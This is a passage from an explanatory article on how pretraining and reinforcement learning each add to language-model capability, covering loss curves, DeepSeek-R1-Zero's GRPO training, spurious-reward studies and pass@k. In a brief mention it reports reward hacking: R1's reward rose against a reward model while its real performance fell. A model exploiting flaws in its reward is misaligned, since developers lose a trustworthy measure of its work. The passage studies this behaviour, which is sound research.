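| Model with major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | 47% |

The last column is a geometric mean of per-token probabilities. These multiply over a passage, so even a rise from 40 to 47 percent makes a large difference. Over 100 tokens, or perhaps ten lines of code, the later model gives the real text about $e^{15}$ times the probability that GPT-4 does, a factor of more than three million.

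### Pachocki's case for pretraining

Pachocki starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A model that predicts unfamiliar code well has learned regularities that hold beyond its training data, some of them deep. For example, working out what the earlier lines of a function compute helps the model predict the last line. In this view, pretraining creates the intelligence, and the other methods direct it towards particular uses. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

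Pachocki's most striking example is mathematics. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written solutions to open problems on one day in October 2026. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* put the number of papers at 722. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. For 42 percent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

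These results are strong evidence of capability gain as defined earlier. Mathematicians had not solved the problems, and GPT-4 would almost certainly not have solved them in any practical number of attempts. It is less clear which stage of training produced the gain. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens of output. Pretraining does not directly teach a model to keep working on one problem for that long, and pretraining loss does not measure whether it can. Pachocki notes in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, does not lower the model's perplexity.

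A simple calculation illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each step wrong 0.5 percent of the time. It will complete the proof without a mistake 0.7 percent of the time. If the error rate halves, it will succeed about 8 percent of the time. Better pretraining could halve the error rate. Reinforcement learning that taught the model to notice and repair half its mistakes would have the same effect on the proofs, with no change at all in the pretraining loss. (Real losses don't convert into error rates this neatly.)

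Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but no one can tell from the loss which abilities to expect. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A link between loss and ability noticed only afterwards is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, particularly when OpenAI was changing its post-training over the same years.

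### The faster fall in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, plotted the loss of OpenAI's models by date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The fit excludes the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and slightly less than one at the later rate.

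The exact ratio is uncertain because the estimate uses only 13 models. METR puts it between about four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The earlier straight line also obscures how unevenly the loss fell. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As Mowshowitz reads the chart, it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

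Part of the flat stretch could come from a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o. Larger vocabularies tend to produce longer tokens, so the same code needs fewer of them and each is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 5 percent fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token would be equivalent to 0.859 per old one. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change. If they don't, GPT-4o's pretraining was better than it looks on the chart.

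The philosopher Toby Ord raised two other doubts. The first was that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI calls the amount of held-out data small. The second was that newer models train on more code, so a test made of code could exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov checked this on open-weight models, using web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all from after the models' training, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the results.

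The acceleration, if real, may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) criticised METR's analysis for omitting public information about OpenAI's research. gw says OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a new base model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could apply its accumulated improvements all at once, with much more computing power than before, and follow with another large run within about six months. The steep rise would then partly reflect two years of improvements arriving together, and would not show that research had permanently become seven times faster. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

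Better data could test this. OpenAI's chart plots its points against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a curve to small models that relates loss to training compute. With a fixed training method, more compute moves a model along such a curve to a lower loss. A better method lowers the curve itself, so a model reaches a lower loss with the same compute. A company can lower its loss either way, and a chart of loss against time doesn't distinguish the two.

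METR's researchers found that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break to match the one in the loss. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, they hypothesise that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves, and OpenAI's models may have relied on that skill and on lower loss in different proportions over time. This would explain how capability could have risen quickly while the loss was flat, and then shown no sudden jump when the loss began to fall.

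### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. The two companies' curves can be compared only loosely, by shape, because each company measures its models on its own code. METR judged that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

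Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit based on the loss would leave out reinforcement learning. He illustrates this by comparing three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index used inside Anthropic. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that a later reasoning model, o3, scores 149 with roughly the same loss. If that index has about the same scale as Epoch's, on which the best models improved by 16.6 points a year, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is more than a year of progress across the industry.

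Other measurements show the same timing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several trend lines on four measures of capability. On three of them, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These gains began in 2024, in the middle of the flat part of OpenAI's loss curve. These three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth, which allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

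Capability growth sped up at different times at different companies, which makes the speedup harder to attribute to a general change in the industry. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. One would expect this timing if each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, although others attribute Anthropic's later change to AI help with its research.

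This evidence doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that companies began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they let models write long chains of reasoning and used more computing power on each answer. A model that has learned to reason at length must generate more tokens for each answer, so the 22-point gap partly reflects extra computation at the time of use.

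The second drawback Kaplan raises is that companies could game the measure by giving a capable model a high loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A company could do this less obviously by training a model to give one token in every thousand a probability of $e^{-100}$. This would add about 0.1 to the average loss, two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, and users might hardly notice. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could respond with a short training pass to bring out any ability that a company had hidden.

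Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to work harder on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. That worry makes sense only if later training can still add a great deal. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They cite no experiment to support this judgment, but it is nearly the opposite of the common account, in which post-training only refines abilities the model already has.

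### More than one large run

The claim that there was one large training run is roughly right for a single base model, but wrong for a product such as ChatGPT, which has run on a succession of base models. OpenAI's chart does not show exactly how many, since several of its 13 models may share a base model, as GPT-4o and o1 appear to, given that they have the same loss. But post-training does not affect the base model's loss, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 to 0.76 must come from further pretraining, and in practice largely from new runs.

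A product's name doesn't reliably show how the underlying model was improved. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 with little change in loss, then from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 with what Mowshowitz calls a huge leap. A user who upgraded at each release would have seen steady improvement throughout, but couldn't have told that most of it came from post-training in the first period and that pretraining had begun to contribute heavily in the second.

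According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years, so running the same process on a larger computer would not be enough to explain the gains. Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time. That figure is still about 320 times what OpenAI used to pretrain the largest GPT-3, but lower than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan nevertheless considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to find and test better algorithms as well as to train the final model.

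Training new base models is therefore a major source of capability that the common account leaves out, but it is not self-improvement. GPT-4's weights did not change when OpenAI trained its successors. People decided what data and method to use and when to start, and each run produced a different model. According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet direct a research programme.

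### Why the curves give no percentage for post-training

Ivanov's estimate comes closest to dividing a model's ability into a share from pretraining and a share from everything later. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the loss of its base model. With the loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. The ratio of the two is the 52 percent reported earlier.

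The 52 percent figure describes the speed of improvement over 18 months, not the share of a model's ability that comes from post-training. The release date also stands in for everything else that changed over time, including how much the models wrote before answering. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as GPT-6.2 or Claude, particularly if companies stopped improving pretraining and put all their effort elsewhere.

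Even perfect data might not yield a percentage, because the two stages can multiply each other's effects. In the example from the section on GPT-4, one round of reinforcement learning multiplied the odds of a right answer by 148. Suppose that an old base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a new one solves it once in 100:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
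|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| New base model | 1% | 60% |

The credit given to pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on which change is made first. If the old base model is replaced before reinforcement learning is applied, pretraining gets credit for 1 percentage point and reinforcement learning for 59. If reinforcement learning is applied first, it gets credit for 1.5 points and pretraining for more than 58. Both calculations are correct, and the final model is the same. Pachocki can therefore point to the loss and Kaplan to the gap between GPT-4o and o3 without contradicting each other. Neither observation would settle whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable, since in this example it only reweights answers that the base model could already give.

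Filling in such a table for real models would require applying the same post-training to several base models with different losses and testing each one before and after. OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves show only the loss before post-training. The closest experiment is *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, discussed earlier, which found that the results of reinforcement learning depended on what the model could already do.

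## How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment that shows the effect of reinforcement learning unusually clearly. Its engineers trained a pretrained base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised fine-tuning. The share of attempts the model got right on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. By comparison, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had raised GPT-4's average exam score by 0.3 percentage points.

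DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), covers two models. The experiment produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the company later built DeepSeek-R1, a more polished model for the public.

### The starting model and the rewards

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. For the experiment, DeepSeek put each question into a short template with instructions to reason first, then answer, and to put markers around each part.

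A program gave the model two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct result and one for enclosing its reasoning in the required tags. The program judged correctness by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code on test cases. Nobody graded the reasoning or showed the model an example of good reasoning. DeepSeek suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried, partly because people tend to leave their checking and backtracking out of written solutions.

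DeepSeek also avoided using a reward model like InstructGPT's for these problems, because a language model trained against one for long enough tends to exploit its flaws. When the company later used a reward model to make R1 more helpful, the reward kept rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell.

The problems DeepSeek used for training in the project included about 26,000 in mathematics, from school exams to international olympiads, and 17,000 from programming contests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

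### GRPO step by step

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. They differ because of the randomness in picking tokens.
2. The program gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

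$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.
5. It repeats the process with new questions and the updated model.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and all of them use the markers properly, so that the format reward makes no difference. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The numbers change with the difficulty of the question:

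| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

A correct answer is reinforced much more strongly when it is the only success on a hard question than when it is one of many on an easy question. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so any pointless detour in a correct answer is reinforced too. Only over many answers are useful steps reinforced more than detours, because they appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

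For step 4, the algorithm looks for weights that increase

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the new probability of answer $i$ divided by its old probability. The clip function keeps the model from changing too much in response to one batch. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, raising a right answer's probability by more than 20 percent in a single round doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, as in the training of GPT-4.

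That penalty hardly restrained R1-Zero. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. In the reweighting formula from the section on GPT-4, a reward of 1 with this $\beta$ would multiply the odds of a right answer by $e^{1000}$. In practice, learning was limited by whether the model ever produced a right answer to reinforce.

PPO, the older algorithm used for InstructGPT, uses a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This is difficult when the model may correct a mistake later in the answer. GRPO saves memory and computing power by using the group's average reward instead of a second network's predictions.

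Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers generated for each, for a total of 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, and DeepSeek put its cost at $202,000, not counting pretraining.

### What improved

The AIME score differs between versions of DeepSeek's report. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from the first version, gives 71.0 percent instead of 77.9. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent. All three scores are well above the average human contestant's.

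Memorised answers could inflate the AIME score, because the 2024 exam took place before DeepSeek stopped collecting pretraining data that July. The company removed passages that overlapped with test questions but acknowledges that paraphrases may remain. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad is a better check because it took place after data collection ended. R1-Zero scored 88.1 percent on it, compared with 43.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base.

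R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither reward depended on length. It increasingly reconsidered earlier steps and tried other approaches. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found they became five to seven times as frequent. In one algebra problem, a partly trained version interrupted its working to write "Wait, wait" and call this an "aha moment", a phrase DeepSeek's researchers adopted for the change in behaviour.

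At step 8,200 of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the report credits that change with a jump in both length and accuracy. The report's description of the growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications" is therefore overstated. The word "wait", the best-known sign of spontaneous reasoning, was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. That last increase came at about the time the engineers doubled the limit, so DeepSeek's data can't separate the effect of the higher limit from that of the model's own adaptation.

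R1-Zero also had unplanned and unwelcome behaviours, such as mixing English and Chinese within a single answer and writing reasoning that was hard to read. It scored 46.6 percent on a test of following instructions, compared with 86.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

To build R1, DeepSeek took several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another model rewrite them for readability, and fine-tuned the base model on them. This improved instruction-following but lowered the AIME score to 59.0 percent. More reinforcement learning and another round of fine-tuning raised the score to 79.8 percent, about two points above R1-Zero's. The supervised examples greatly improved R1's readability and instruction-following but added very little to its mathematical ability.

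### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the claim that reinforcement learning had created the self-checking by giving 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started. The base model already produced a fair number of reflections, with phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers with reflections were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

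This is unsurprising given DeepSeek's account of the pretraining data. The web pages contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers deliberately, but acknowledges that the base model may have learned from other companies' models through them.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. Several studies found reflection or error correction in base models, while one reported that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion parameters. That study did not report how often the base model used self-verification phrases, so it can't show that training created them.

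A base model that sometimes writes "wait" already has some of what it needs to check its work, but it may not check at the right moment or make good use of what it finds. Reinforcement learning could have improved both, even if the base model already had the habit of checking. Counting how often the model writes "wait" can't show this improvement, because the word is counted whether or not the model goes on to find a mistake.

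### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that some models improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with the right answer. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models with rewards that were random, depended only on format, or went to wrong answers (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026). On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, correct rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4 (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026).

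Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information about mathematics, so their effects on the model should cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations for why they did not.

The clip function may favour what the model already does. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1 percent reaches the limit at 1.2 percent, while a token at 90 percent can never reach its limit, which would be 108 percent. Random updates could then favour common habits over rare ones. Qwen2.5-Math has a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help with these problems.

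Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On a new set of problems, only training with correct rewards steadily improved the score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that putting questions into the official chat format sharply reduces the Qwen base model's score. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to that format and recovering the score it had without the format.

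The third explanation is that random rewards help models that are already strong. Its supporters calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter, and they also report gains in other model families.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) investigated what random rewards act on by training an OLMo-2 model, from an open research project, with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens instead of mathematics problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper's explanation is that the instruction alone can bring out a useful way of working, which some of the random updates then reinforce. This would be a very pure case of elicitation, since neither the strings nor the rewards contained anything to learn.

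These experiments give good reason to distrust gains on old tests, particularly gains reported only for Qwen models. Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse in the original comparison, and Qwen's gains mostly vanished on the 2025 AIME. The experiments are weaker evidence about R1-Zero, which improved by 62 points on one exam and did very well on another held after its pretraining data ended. The most direct test would be to train DeepSeek-V3-Base with random rewards.

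### The exploration limit

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. All the rewards equal the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this failure is hard to notice, because the usual charts of loss and accuracy look stable even as the updates stop having any effect.

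The chance that a group contains at least one success is simply pass@k with $k$ equal to the size of the group, a connection that *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) draws. With 16 answers and a success rate of 1 in 10,000, it is

$$1 - 0.9999^{16} \approx 0.0016$$

or 0.16 percent. The model would need about 625 groups, or 10,000 answers, to expect a single success. R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times, so it would almost certainly have learned nothing directly from a question this hard.

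*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a toy task in which a model must press coloured buttons in the right order. When the code was green-blue-red, the model succeeded 60 percent of the time before training, and GRPO raised this to 100 percent within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. GRPO draws each new group independently, so the model may repeat codes that have already failed, whereas a person would write them down and try others.

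Real training sets have the same difficulty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied this kind of training to a range of base models, found that it fails unless the problems are about as hard as the base model can handle. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems harder than that the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent, even with 16 attempts at each. The paper proposes giving the model the opening part of a reference solution, long enough that it sometimes finishes the rest correctly. This made many of the dead-zone problems usable, but it requires reference solutions.

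The limit is less strict for a large collection of problems than for a single problem. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving each of 10,000 hard questions, one pass with 16 attempts at each would produce about 16 successes, and training would reinforce each one as strongly as possible. Practice on easier questions can also help with harder ones. In R1-Zero's case, accuracy on the easiest three of five levels of mathematics problems quickly reached 90 to 95 percent. Accuracy on the hardest level started at about 55 percent, well above the point where successes are too rare to learn from, and climbed to 90 percent over the whole run.

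### How little information a reward carries

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning has a more basic handicap. In pretraining, the model is given the right token after each prediction, which provides about 3 bits of new information per token for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens before it receives any feedback, and that feedback is only whether the final answer was right, which is at most 1 bit. This is at least 30,000 times less information per token, and 3 million times less for tasks that take a million tokens.

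One bit per answer is also a best case. The information in a right-or-wrong reward is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which reaches 1 only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000 it is about 0.0015, because a failure is no surprise. *bits per sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, makes this its main point. Information per unit of computing power is the number of samples per unit multiplied by the information per sample, and both are low for most of the training.

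R1-Zero could have learned at most 5.3 million bits from being told which of its 5.3 million answers were right, one bit for each. That is less than 700 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. By Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, its base model's pretraining text provided about 44 trillion bits, roughly 8 million times as much.

A small amount of information may have been enough to raise the model's score from 15.6 percent to 77.9 because that information was about success at the task. Ord notes that his information estimates are upper limits on learning, and that a bit about success can be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty comment on a website. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops this point, arguing that most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any particular task, which makes the relevant part hard to pick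 out, whereas all of the information in a reward concerns the task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly describes the reward as a small signal cleanly separated from the noise.

The reply accepts Ord's arithmetic and uses it to explain why reinforcement learning needs a strong base model. A few million bits are enough to teach a model that can already do algebra to check its algebra, but not to teach it English. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model predicts text that resembles the later tasks, so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

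Ord expects the shortage of information to reduce the breadth of models' abilities more than their depth, so that models become excellent at what companies train them on without improving much elsewhere. R1-Zero fits this view because it is very strong at mathematics and poor at following instructions, though its lack of supervised fine-tuning could explain the weakness equally well.

### The growing share of computing power

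R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used much less computation than the pretraining of its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, puts that pretraining at about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. At 400 trillion operations per second per processor, this would take about 2.3 million processor-hours. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 processor-hours, or roughly 4 percent of that figure, compared with 1.6 percent for InstructGPT.

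Since then the proportions appear to have reversed. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk Lambert (2026) gave at Cornell in November 2026, showed estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic used their combined computing power. By these estimates, pretraining fell from 67 percent of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7 percent in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from 5 percent to 55 percent. Counting only those two categories, post-training's share rose from about 7 percent to 89 percent.

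These are an outside firm's estimates, and the most recent quarters are the least certain. They also cover everything the companies run, so they don't give the split for any one model. Even a large error would still leave post-training well ahead of pretraining.

Much of the growth comes from longer tasks. Lambert cites Microsoft AI's figures for a million attempts in one day of training. The median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes for software engineering, with 249 exchanges between the model and its tools. At that pace, a group of 16 software attempts takes about 25 hours of running time in total and yields at most 16 bits of information if the reward is pass or fail. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured the energy used to build a set of open reasoning models. It found that reinforcement learning used more energy than any other post-training stage,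 and that most of that energy went to generating the attempts.

Spending more of the training budget on reinforcement learning makes sense once the base model is good enough to benefit. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with only 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the total budget grew.

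The share cannot keep growing for long, however. Going from 5 to 55 percent multiplied the computing power for post-training by 11, on top of any growth in the companies' total, but the share can't double again. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argued that companies could make such large increases only because they started from so little. He estimated from OpenAI's published results that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computing power on each answer. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on how long a task AI models can complete, attributed much of the recent speedup to reinforcement learning while it still took little computing power, and predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. Because pretraining loss began falling faster in 2026, a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning might not show up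 in overall scores.

### What was spontaneous

R1-Zero came to write longer answers, go back over its steps and try a second method more often because doing so led to right answers, which earned rewards. The behaviour was spontaneous in the sense that DeepSeek's engineers did not tell the model to do these things. Its mixing of languages was equally unplanned, so calling a behaviour spontaneous does not mean it is clever.

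R1-Zero generated the text it learned from, but people supplied almost everything else. They chose the base model and pretrained it on text full of worked solutions. They collected the problems, wrote the program that checked the results against answer keys and test cases, and told the model in every prompt to reason before answering. They paid for the processors, raised the length limit partway through, and ended the run after 10,400 steps.

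During the run, one gain did make the next easier. When the success rate on a question rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the chance that a group of 16 answers includes a correct one rises from 1.6 percent to 81 percent, so the model learns from that question far more often. But a question becomes less useful as the model gets close to always answering it correctly. At a success rate of 99 percent, about 85 percent of groups contain only correct answers, and the model learns nothing from those groups. To keep improving, R1-Zero would have needed harder problems with answers that a program could check, and it had no way to produce them.

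## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Reinforcement learning may have raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score by enabling the model to solve new problems, or by making it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University investigated this on smaller models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), allowing many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. Other researchers have since disputed how to measure this and what follows from it.

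### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw $k$ answers to each problem and see whether any is right, but the result varies a lot from one draw to the next. Yue and colleagues instead draw a larger number of answers, $n$, count the right ones, $c$, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ answers that contain no right one. Suppose a model writes 10 answers and 2 are right. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10, and 56 of them leave out both right answers, so pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 78 percent. The score on a test is the average pass@$k$ over its problems.

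A model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. For example, a base model might solve problem A half the time and problem B 1 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve A 95 percent of the time and never solve B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 57.4% | 50.0% |
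| 64 | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who takes the first answer, but the base model overtakes it at the fifth attempt and is the better choice for someone who can check 256 answers.

In a real experiment, nobody could know that the trained model never solves B, because a model that solves B 1 percent of the time still has a 7.6 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

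### The Tsinghua experiment

Yue and colleagues tested mathematics mainly on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Other teams had already trained versions of these models by reinforcement learning, mostly with GRPO. The problems ranged from grade-school exercises to the AIME, and each model tried every problem between 128 and 1,024 times. The researchers also tested programming, as well as mathematics problems with diagrams. Every base model received the same prompt as its trained version, without worked examples.

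The same pattern appeared in all three areas. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Trained models also give less varied answers, but this does not fully explain the difference. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's answers to match the base model's, the trained model still fell short.

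To see how the effect developed, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

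The first 150 steps more than doubled the single-attempt score on new problems and lowered the score at 256 attempts by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by only 3.2 points on new problems, compared with 16.4 on the training problems, and lowered the score at 256 attempts by another 4.4 points. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the training set about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its own 1.6 times. Much of the later drop at 256 attempts may therefore come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems.

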